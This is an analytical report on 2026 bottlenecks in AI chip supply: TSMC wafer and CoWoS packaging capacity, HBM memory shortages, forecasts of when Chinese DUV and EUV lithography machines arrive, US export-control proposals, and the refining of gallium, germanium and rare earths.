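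Spare capacity for 3-nanometre wafers shrank in 2026. Accelerators moved to them from 4-nanometre wafers before most high-end phones and PCs had left for 2-nanometre ones, so both groups competed for the same supply. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that companies settle most chip designs one to three years ahead and that Samsung and Intel lag behind TSMC, which left buyers with practically one supplier. TSMC's managers named the company's wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI as early as January 2026, according to StatementDog's transcript of its earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

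That can be true alongside Epoch's finding that memory was the bottleneck and Wei's statement in July that packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, because different companies run out of different things. TrendForce reports that Nvidia saw the shortages coming and reserved wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google secured some components too late and could not grow as fast as its demand.

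### From wafers to accelerators

Packaging capacity sets a component ceiling on accelerators. The midpoints of the analysts' figures show how quickly capacity grew.

| End of | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 159% |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 87% |

Capacity would double in about nine months at the 2024 growth rate and in about thirteen months at the 2025 rate. If it grew steadily through 2025, it averaged 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 over the year.

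The next number needed is how many packages fit on a wafer. Epoch's figures for Amazon's Trainium2 allow a rough calculation. Taking its estimates of quarterly sales and its eight-week lag, about 1.2 million of these chips went into packaging in 2025. Subtracting the wafers that Nvidia, AMD and Google used from the four companies' total leaves Amazon with about 48,000. That comes to 25 good chips per wafer. Epoch puts the yield of the mature type of CoWoS, which Amazon uses, at 95 to 99 percent, so at 97 percent each wafer has room for about 26 packages. The ceiling is then:

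645,000 wafers × 26 packages × 0.97 yield = about 16 million accelerators

This figure is rough. If the four companies' share of CoWoS were 86 percent instead of 87, the same calculation would give about 19 million, and at 88 percent it would give about 14 million. The calculation also assumes that every accelerator is the size of a Trainium2. Nvidia's largest chips take up more of the wafer, so the real ceiling was lower.

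Better yields can no longer add much to TSMC's output of CoWoS packages. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported a yield above 98 percent, and each further percentage point raises output by only about 1 percent. Package size matters far more. TSMC measures it against the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The company already mass-produces packages five times that area and is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large as that area, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of its October 2026 earnings call. If TSMC doubled its wafers while packages grew from five to nine times the exposure area, it could make at most 11 percent more packages. Each would contain much more computing power, however, so forecasts of AI's computing capacity should not be based on chip counts alone.

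### How long new capacity takes

TSMC usually puts the time to build a fab at two to three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Developing a new generation of processors, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years, and Wei told investors that there are no shortcuts. Packaging equipment arrives much sooner. Chen (2026) gave lead times of at least seven to nine months in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave eight months. These shorter lead times help explain why TSMC could ease the packaging shortage first.

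| Facility | Starting point | Volume production | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 3-nanometre fab, Taiwan | Announced October 2026 | First half of 2028 | 14 to 20 months |
| TSMC 3-nanometre fab, Arizona | Building finished by April 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | At least 14 months |
| SK hynix HBM packaging line, Indiana | Cleanroom opens in second half of 2028 | Third quarter of 2029 | 6 to 15 months |
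| CoWoS packaging line | Equipment ordered | Not before the equipment arrives | At least 7 to 9 months |

The first two rows exaggerate Taiwan's advantage in speed. TSMC expects to go from announcement to full production there in about the time that the Arizona fab needs after its building is complete. Focus Taiwan reported in April that construction in Arizona had finished and production was due in the second half of 2027, and TSMC has since moved the date slightly forward. But the Taiwanese schedule is shorter than TSMC's own figure of two to three years, so the company had probably started preparing before it announced the fab. The new fab also joins a large cluster in Tainan, with trained staff and suppliers nearby. Costs differ too, and TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the next few years.

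The schedule for SK hynix's Indiana plant covers only part of memory production. Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) describes the plant as a packaging line for HBM with a research centre. Volume production is due about three years after the schedule was announced in August 2026. In South Korea, SK hynix has brought the timetable for its Yongin site forward by 12 years, but Wang's *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (2026) reported that the company still does not expect to meet demand.

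New memory also has to qualify for each accelerator that will use it. In June 2026 Nvidia approved all three makers of HBM4, the memory generation for its new Rubin chips. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that approval now limits supply more than production capacity does. This may be true for Samsung, which was expected to get only 20 to 30 percent of Nvidia's orders in early estimates. The argument is less convincing for the industry as a whole, because SK hynix already had most of the orders and was also sold out.

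Companies have found a few ways to increase supply faster. TSMC converts machines from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production instead of waiting for a new building. Packaging customers have turned to outside firms such as Amkor and to Intel's rival process. Wei welcomed the competition because more packaging elsewhere lets TSMC sell more wafers. Nvidia reportedly lowered the memory speed it required for Rubin by 13 percent so that more HBM4 would qualify, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). The change traded some performance for more units, as the Jumo 004B's cheaper alloys did.

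### The shortages in late 2026

Processors, memory and packaging were all still in short supply going into November 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple were taking most of TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging. In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, and that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction and was reportedly considering a 20 percent increase in the price of CoWoS.

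The memory shortage looked worse. Customers requested more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix could ship. Including demand still under negotiation, the company had effectively sold its output through 2029, but firm long-term contracts covered just some of that, over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It expected the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Makers of phones, PCs and game consoles were also paying more for memory.

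Earlier forecasts of when the shortages would ease have mostly been too optimistic.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Position at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TSMC | Working to narrow the packaging gap into 2026 | Packaging still short |
| April 2026 | TrendForce | Packaging shortage begins to ease slightly by 2027 | Open |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Memory shortage continues through 2027 | SK hynix expects it to last through 2030 |
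| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Advanced wafers become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years | Already short |
| June 2026 | TrendForce | Packaging gap falls from 20 to 10 percent by the end of 2026 | Open, but prices may be about to rise |
| Before October 2026 | Some market observers | Memory glut in 2027 | Unlikely on current orders |

The October 2025 entry comes from VectorShift's summary of TSMC's earnings call and is closer to an aim than a forecast. A 10 percent gap would still be a shortage, so TrendForce's June figure is consistent with Wei's complaint a month later.

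Packaging stayed short even though capacity grew faster than the forecasters expected, because demand grew faster still. Epoch's model uses analysts' figures of 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) now puts the figure at about 130,000 and reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from more than 30 percent in April to slightly above 40 percent in July and about 44 percent in October.

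Demand is also the weakest part of the forecasts for 2029 and 2030. SK hynix benefits when customers expect long shortages, because this encourages them to sign contracts early, and buyers who fear a shortage may ask for more than they need. Wei joked in July that every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore sends its own teams to American data centres to check construction and power supplies, so that its chips do not end up in storage. In October it reported that the sites were well prepared.

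Investors were less sure, and by late October SK hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because of delays in building data centres and doubts about the returns on AI spending. The Bank of Korea estimated that cuts in that spending by large American technology companies could lower South Korea's exports by as much as $100 billion. Cuts on that scale could end the shortages before the new plants open, at a time that calculations of wafers or memory stacks could not have predicted.

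## Lithography machines: ASML's record and forecasts for China

TSMC prints its processors with lithography machines, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. China has none because the United States pushed the Dutch government to block a sale in 2019, and export controls have kept them out since. Chinese firms are trying to build their own. In June 2026, a forecast based on ASML's history put Chinese versions of the older of the two main types in the mid-2030s and of the newer type near 2040. A month later, Reuters reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing the older type. Whether that refutes the forecast depends on which milestone the forecast predicted, a detail some press coverage left out.

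### How the machines print

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and lenses project a smaller copy of the pattern onto a wafer. The wafer has a coating called photoresist, which changes where light hits it, so other machines can etch the pattern into the silicon. A chip needs dozens of layers, and each has to line up with the ones below it to within a few nanometres, an alignment that engineers call overlay.

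The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machine uses 193 nm light from an argon fluoride laser. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, whereas air would keep it below 1. The limit is then 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use 13.5 nm light with a numerical aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nm.

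Despite the label, the finest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide, which is still too narrow for a single DUV exposure. Chipmakers therefore use multipatterning, which in its simplest form means printing every second line in one exposure and the lines in between in another. TSMC began 7 nm production with immersion DUV machines in 2018.

Repeated exposures take time and reduce yield. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers, each needing four exposures on a DUV machine but only one on an EUV machine, and each exposure leaves 99 percent of the chips usable. Ten exposures leave 90 percent usable, while forty leave 67 percent. The DUV machine also needs four times as many exposures per wafer, so a fab needs more machines for the same output. A machine that prints 28 nm chips in single exposures may therefore be too slow, or have too poor an overlay, to be useful for 7 nm, even with the same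 laser and water.

### Why EUV took more than twenty years

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI, wrote *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* with the publication The Substrate. The report includes a timeline of ASML's own progress in photolithography.

| Year | Step in EUV development |
|---|---|
| 1997 | A consortium called EUV LLC begins commercial development |
| 1999 | ASML joins |
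| 2006 to 2008 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | First full prototype |
| 2017 | First machine for high-volume production ships |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV commercially, for 7 nm chips |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV for 5 nm chips |

ASML's first problem was producing EUV light. No ordinary laser emits it, so the machine fires high-powered lasers at droplets of tin about 25 microns wide, turning them into a plasma that does. ASML tried xenon before settling on tin. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) explains that most materials absorb EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even very good EUV mirrors lose about 30 percent of the light at each reflection. Ten reflections leave about 3 percent, so the source has to be extremely bright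 for the machine to print wafers at a useful speed.

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Some of them, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, were already the best in the world. ASML bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, in 2013. It spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company to keep the work going.

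It took 22 years to get from the consortium to commercial use, and 13 of those came after ASML shipped its first demonstration machine. Much of that time went into making the machines reliable and fast enough to earn money. Only chipmakers could help with that, because the faults showed up when wafers went through working fabs. A TSMC director described TSMC and ASML as "one team". The Japanese makers Canon and Nikon failed at this stage.

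### The machines China already had

Export controls kept EUV machines out of China but let many DUV machines through. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. The US House Select Committee on the CCP complained in its investigation, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, that toolmakers had kept supplying China with "vast quantities" of highly capable equipment. The Dutch government, which already controlled exports of ASML's newest immersion models, expanded its licensing on September 7, 2024, when it took over the licensing of two older models from Washington, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. One of those older models, which ASML first shipped in 2015, can make 7 nm chips by multipatterning, and China has bought it in large numbers.

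These purchases helped make possible an earlier surprise, Huawei's release in August 2023 of the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. American controls introduced in October 2022 had aimed to keep Chinese fabs from making logic chips at 14 nm or below. China had no EUV machines, but this did not rule out making 7 nm chips, because TSMC had used a substitute commercially five years before.

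The phone was much weaker evidence about Chinese lithography machines, since no Chinese company had an immersion machine on the market. SMIC's stock of imported machines let it start early but limited how much it could make. To expand 7 nm production, China needs either more imported machines, which the Dutch government can block, or its own.

### Two Chinese toolmakers and a third

China has long wanted to make its own lithography machines. A technical roadmap for the Made in China 2025 plan, quoted in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, called for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's 90 nm machines before 2020. It also called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

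Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002 to build DUV machines, missed the first target by a wide margin. Its steady sales have come from simpler machines, which customers use mostly for packaging. It sold about $50 million worth of a basic DUV model in the early 2010s and then dropped it for lack of interest. It has sold hardly any 90 nm machines since building a prototype in 2011. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine".

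Yuliangsheng, a younger firm with links to Huawei, moved faster. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion machine, with mass production planned for as early as 2027. Tom's Hardware thought SMIC was more likely printing first test patterns with the machine than making chips. In another article, it compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, designed in 2008 for 32 nm processes.

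The AI Futures Project's June 2026 forecast named SMEE and Yuliangsheng as China's two major lithography firms, but Shanghai had set up a third, Aishengna, in August 2023.

### The June 2026 forecast

The forecasters chose two milestones: Chinese DUV machines capable of 7 nm production entering large-scale commercial use, and Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm production doing so. They then calculated base rates from ASML's history in two ways.

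Their industry-level method measures how long the world's chip industry took to bring a technology from its start to commercial maturity, and adds that interval to the date when China started. Their product-level method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine, and adds the time ASML needed to advance from there.

| Milestone and method | Interval elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Result |
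|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry level, early | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry level, late | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 27 years | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product level, early | ASML's machines of 2007 to its 7 nm-capable model (2015): 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
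| DUV, product level, late | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry level, early | Consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 23 years | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry level, late | The same 23 years | Serious commercial effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product level, early | ASML's demonstration machine of 2008 to 5 nm production (2020): 12 years | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
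| EUV, product level, late | ASML's demonstration machine of 2006 to 5 nm production (2020): 14 years | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The midpoints are 2035 and mid-2034 for DUV, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. The close agreement on DUV depends heavily on the choice of starting points. Pairing SMEE's founding with the 27-year interval gives 2029, and pairing its first DUV machine with the 30-year interval gives 2041. The forecasters chose pairings that match similar events, but they concede that SMEE in 2002 started more from scratch than ASML did.

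Another weakness of the industry-level method for DUV is that nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips in 1991. The industry went through many generations first, and each had to earn back its cost before the next. Much of the 27 years therefore reflects how quickly demand for smaller chips grew, and a country that wants 7 nm chips from the start doesn't have to wait for that demand. I expect this to matter less for EUV, because ASML was struggling with the technology itself for most of EUV's development.

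The product-level method avoids most of this problem, but its two DUV dates use different milestones. The early date, 2033, is based on the number of years until ASML shipped a machine that could make 7 nm chips. The late date, 2036, is based on the number of years until a chipmaker used such machines in commercial production, which is the event being forecast.

Both methods also depend on a single company's history, much as forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb depended on the American timetable.

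### Reasons to move the dates

The AI Futures Project presents its dates as starting points and lists reasons to adjust them, without settling on a final figure. Several reasons favour earlier dates:

- Chinese engineers know which approach worked, so they can skip dead ends such as xenon.
- They can learn from stolen secrets, former ASML staff and dismantled machines. People in China's EUV project said that without former ASML employees the prototype would have been "nearly impossible".
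- The state is paying. The third phase of its main chip fund has $48 billion to invest, with lithography as an explicit target, so suppliers don't need to see a market before they start.
- Demand could exceed 100 machines a year, where ASML's early EUV customers bought tens.
- AI systems can help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine and with simulations that replace some experiments.

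A different light source could also help. A group linked to Tsinghua University wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator and has reportedly received money for a test site. But even with the light source, much work would remain to build a machine that prints chips, and the forecasters are right to be sceptical.

The reasons for later dates mostly concern suppliers and customers. Chinese optics and materials firms lack the decades of commercial experience that Zeiss had. China's producers hold less than 1 percent of even the DUV photoresist market, so a Chinese machine might still depend on Japanese chemicals. Chinese chipmakers are younger than TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer. Export controls on other chipmaking tools also make it harder to test a lithography machine on advanced chips.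 A fab that can still get an ASML machine has little reason to risk its yield on a Chinese one.

Knowing what worked for ASML shortens the search for a design, so it should help China most in building a first working machine. The obstacles China faces affect the next stage, going from a prototype to commercial production, which took up most of ASML's time on EUV. China could therefore build a prototype early and still reach commercial production on ASML's schedule or later.

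### Five machines in Shanghai

On July 27, 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV machines. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The next day, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, published by Reuters, identified the company as Aishengna. Two state-owned shareholders had founded it with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital, and it had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

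Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the news cut ASML's market value by about $44 billion and that ASML makes about 130 machines a year. Aishengna's plan for 2027 would also come to less than half of the roughly 45 DUV machines a year that China imported between 2021 and 2024.

These comparisons may not hold for long. Going from five machines to 20 would quadruple output in a year, and two more years of growth at that rate would take it past 300. But this growth is only planned, and how well the machines work is a harder question. Potkin's source said that they needed further testing and remained far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that producing a handful of machines does not show that they are fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

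Reuters expected deliveries during 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. If so, it had shipped its planned output for the year by the end of July. However, the machines were still entering validation, and All About Industries also describes the first deliveries as mainly a testing phase.

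### Did the forecast fail?

ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) compared the July news with the forecast, which it noted was "barely a month old". Its headline said analysts "wrote off" China's ambitions. But the forecast's earliest date was 2032, not the mid-2030s, and that date was for a different event.

| | Forecast milestone | Reported by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 7 nm | 28 nm |
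| Stage | Large-scale commercial use | Validation at chipmakers |
| Quantity | No figure given | About five machines in 2026 and 20 planned for 2027 |

The forecast has not failed by its own milestone, and it can hardly be judged for several years. But its wording contributed to some of the confusion. The introduction gives the mid-2030s for "immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV)" without mentioning 7 nm, and the forecast does not specify how many machines or wafers count as large-scale. A reader of the introduction alone could reasonably have expected no Chinese immersion machines on the market for years. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) also added to the confusion. Its headline gives 2038 for a 7 nm-capable machine, which matches the latest of the forecast's four DUV dates.

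The news should still bring the forecast forward a little. The forecasters had expected Yuliangsheng's machine to reach mass production in 2027 and to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is that good, the product-level method can start from 2026 instead. ASML's 7 nm-capable model came six years after the NXT:1950i, and TSMC's 7 nm production came nine years after it. The same intervals would give 2032 to 2035 for China, one year earlier than before. Even those dates may be too early, because ASML's customers could use the NXT:1950i, while Aishengna's are still testing their machines.

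The main surprise was that one company had combined teams from two firms that outsiders had seen as rivals. Chinese executives had complained that the country's efforts were fragmented, and combining the teams could avoid some of the resulting waste. The company had appeared in corporate records since 2023, but it had no website and had published nothing about its work.

In September the Swiss bank UBS predicted that China would reach high-volume production of immersion DUV machines in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS thought EUV machines unlikely within a decade. The DUV dates look much earlier than those in the June forecast, but UBS did not require the machines to make 7 nm chips. If the first high-volume Chinese machines match the NXT:1950i, and upgrading them takes the six years ASML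 needed, 7 nm-capable machines would follow in 2034 to 2037.

The EUV estimates agree more directly. TNW reports that UBS compared patents on light sources and lasers, and found China about where ASML was 15 years before it mass-produced EUV machines. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, the midpoint of the industry-level forecast. The two estimates are only partly independent, because UBS also assumed that China would follow ASML's timetable. Patents are an uncertain measure of progress, since a firm can patent a light source long before it can run one reliably in a fab.

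### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year, a surprise to outsiders, who had not known it existed. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made working chips. The team had built it partly from old ASML machines and second-hand parts bought through intermediaries, and about 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to copy them.

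Reuters reported that the official target was to make working chips with the prototype by 2028, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) described 2028 as the target for mass production, a far more ambitious milestone. It quoted Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, who thought a one-off demonstration was possible but a high-volume machine was unlikely within a decade.

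Meeting the official target of working chips in 2028 would be consistent with the June forecast, which assumes that China keeps to ASML's schedule. The forecasters matched China's 2025 prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. ASML had a full prototype two to four years after those machines, and at the same pace China would have one between 2027 and 2029. ASML then needed another ten years to get to TSMC's 5 nm production, which gives the forecast of 2037 to 2039 for China. Later progress could show that China is moving faster than ASML did, for example if a Chinese fab used several EUV machines in regular production in the early 2030s.

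The prototype's dependence on foreign parts is a reason to doubt even that schedule. ASML forbids its main suppliers from selling EUV components to others, so a factory could not rely on parts bought second-hand. China would first have to make its own mirrors, lasers and light sources to the same standard, and the prototype provides little evidence that it can.

### Experts against a crowd

RAND, an American research organisation, used these machines to compare two ways of forecasting. In October 2024 it put two questions to the public on its forecasting site. The first was whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines "capable of high-volume manufacturing (at least 140 wafers per hour)" before January 1, 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines*, 2024). The second was whether one would produce EUV machines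 capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before January 1, 2030. Each threshold was about half the speed of ASML's latest model of that type, and machines for research or demonstration did not count.

| Question | Crowd's final forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 140 wafers an hour, before 2026 | 37% yes | No such machine reported by the deadline |
| EUV, 90 wafers an hour, before 2030 | 45% yes | Open |

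These milestones are much better than most because a wafer rate excludes prototypes and leaves little room for dispute about whether a milestone has been met. RAND announced in advance that it would not score the participants, which gave them less reason to take care.

Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who helped to develop the questions, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that she would compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND analysts. The resulting RAND paper, *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, compared crowd forecasting with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make forecasts, discuss their reasons and revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), which summarises think-tank reports, both groups identified similar factors, but the panel put more weight on how little time China had and was slightly more accurate.

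Only the DUV question had passed its deadline when RAND published in May 2026, so any comparison of accuracy rests on one outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. The crowd's 37 percent scores 0.37², or about 0.14. A panel that said 30 percent would have scored 0.09. A difference of that size on a single question is almost no evidence of which method is better in general.

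The crowd's 37 percent looks too high in hindsight. At the end of November 2024, the deadline was 13 months away and no Chinese company had sold an immersion machine. Even the machines of July 2026 were still in testing. Members of the same site were more cautious in 2022. They gave SMEE a 3 percent chance of listing a new lithography machine on its website, and it did not list one, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

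Other forecasters have been more optimistic about China. In September 2025 participants on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave an 80 percent chance that somebody would use a Chinese immersion machine in volume production before 2028, and a 90 percent chance that a Chinese fab would use EUV in volume production before 2033. The first forecast could well come true without contradicting the June forecast, since the Metaculus question did not require 7 nm chips. The second is hard to reconcile with either the June forecast or UBS's. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years, so even if Patel is right, the date of large-scale production would remain very uncertain.

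### A ban on the remaining imports

How quickly Chinese chipmakers adopt Chinese machines depends partly on what else they can buy. In April 2026, members of the US Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China, according to van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *MATCH Act* (2026) also calls for allies to refuse licences for servicing equipment at listed Chinese plants. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, allies would have 150 days to match the American rules, after which the United States could impose them itself on the grounds that all these machines contain some American technology.

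Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines* notes that all three of Aishengna's reported customers are on the bill's list of firms. ASML has less to lose than it did, because China's share of its sales fell from 42 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to about 16 percent in the first half of 2026. The Dutch government was nevertheless resisting the bill in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might be delayed until 2027.

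A ban would probably hurt Chinese chip production at first, especially if ASML also had to stop servicing the machines already there. The effect on China's lithography industry is less clear, because SMIC and other chipmakers would lose their best reason to avoid domestic machines, and Aishengna would get the long trials in working fabs that SMEE never had. The AI Futures Project considers the adoption of domestic machines one of the most valuable signs to watch, far more valuable than any announcement of a new prototype.

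## Gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets

China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, and of seven of the 17 rare-earth metals in April 2025. Few other countries produce these metals. The United States and its allies, meanwhile, were limiting the chipmaking machines that China could buy. Gallium is used in radar, communications chips and LEDs, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. Neodymium, a rare earth, is the key ingredient of the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in the motors of electric cars and robots. Magnet makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, also rare earths, to keep the magnets strong when hot.

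Production figures suggest that these metals limit technology because too few plants outside China process them, not because they are scarce in nature. Other countries can build more plants, but this takes years.

### Three kinds of scarcity

A metal may be scarce because the ground holds little of it, because few mines or plants recover it, or because few plants can refine it. Investment can add mines and plants, but it can do little about a shortage in the ground. The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes yearly figures that help distinguish these cases.

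| Metal | In the ground | Output in 2025 | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Over 1 million tonnes in bauxite, the ore of aluminium | About 900 tonnes | China makes 99 percent of the primary metal |
| Germanium | Unknown; occurs in some zinc ores and in lignite | No reliable world total | China leads, with about 60 percent |
| Neodymium | Over 75 million tonnes of all rare earths in reserves | 390,000 tonnes of all rare earths mined | Mostly in China |
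| Dysprosium and terbium | Less abundant, but some clays are richer in them | No separate figure | Mostly in China |

The world's bauxite contains enough gallium for over a thousand years of production at the 2025 rate, though nobody could recover all of it. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) estimates that existing plants could make about 1,700 tonnes a year, nearly twice their 2025 output, but 1,600 tonnes of that capacity is in China. Roughly 100 tonnes of capacity elsewhere is idle, including plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, which stopped production between 2013 and 2016.

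Germanium output is harder to judge. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) gives no world total because most producers do not report their output. The 60 percent figure for China's share comes from *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026), a study by two researchers at an Indian policy institute.

The United States mines large amounts of rare earths but has refined little of them. In 2022 its mines produced 42,500 tonnes of rare earths in concentrate, while its plants made only 95 tonnes of compounds and metals, according to Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*. The country exported its ore and imported refined products. By 2025 its plants were making 8,900 tonnes, but it still depended on imports for two-thirds of its consumption.

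Mining also limits the supply of dysprosium and terbium, because few deposits contain much of either. Still, *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) reports that American mines extracted minerals containing these heavier rare earths in 2025, but no American company refined them in sustained commercial quantities.

Reserve figures are less trustworthy than people usually assume, as forecasters of the Soviet bomb found with uranium. Two versions of the survey's 2026 rare-earths chapter differ by 10 million tonnes for Brazil alone, or about 26 years of world mining.

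### How gallium reaches the market

Nobody mines bauxite for its gallium. An average tonne contains about 50 grams, and companies process it to make alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Alcoa's *Gallium Project Factsheet* (2026) describes how a refinery can recover the gallium as well:

1. A chemical liquor dissolves the alumina out of the bauxite, along with some gallium.
2. The refinery takes the alumina out and sends the liquor back to the start, with gallium still in it.
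3. A gallium plant pumps some of this liquor over a resin that holds on to the gallium, then returns the liquor to the refinery.
4. The plant washes the gallium off the resin, purifies it and uses an electric current to turn it into metal.

Outside China, nearly all refineries stop after the second step. When the price of gallium rises, refineries that already have the extra equipment can produce more, but the others have to build a plant first. Yearly output is therefore the smaller of the capacity of refineries with gallium equipment and the recoverable gallium in all the bauxite refined. Equipment is currently the limit, and outside China its capacity is very low.

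Companies have often ignored by-products because the materials add little to a mine's or refinery's profits, according to CSIRO (2024), Australia's national science agency. Production of a by-product can also stop for reasons unrelated to its price. A zinc mine in Tennessee that supplied germanium stopped work in November 2023. The average price of germanium metal nearly tripled, from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025, but the mine stayed shut.

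### What more refineries could yield

Alcoa is building a gallium plant at its Wagerup refinery in Western Australia, with a planned output of 100 tonnes a year. The refinery's permit, DWER's *Works Approval* (2026), allows it to produce up to 2.9 million tonnes of alumina a year. That makes 34 grams of gallium per tonne of alumina. The world produces about 140 million tonnes of alumina a year, roughly 60 percent of it in China, so:

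140 million tonnes × 34 grams = about 4,800 tonnes of gallium a year

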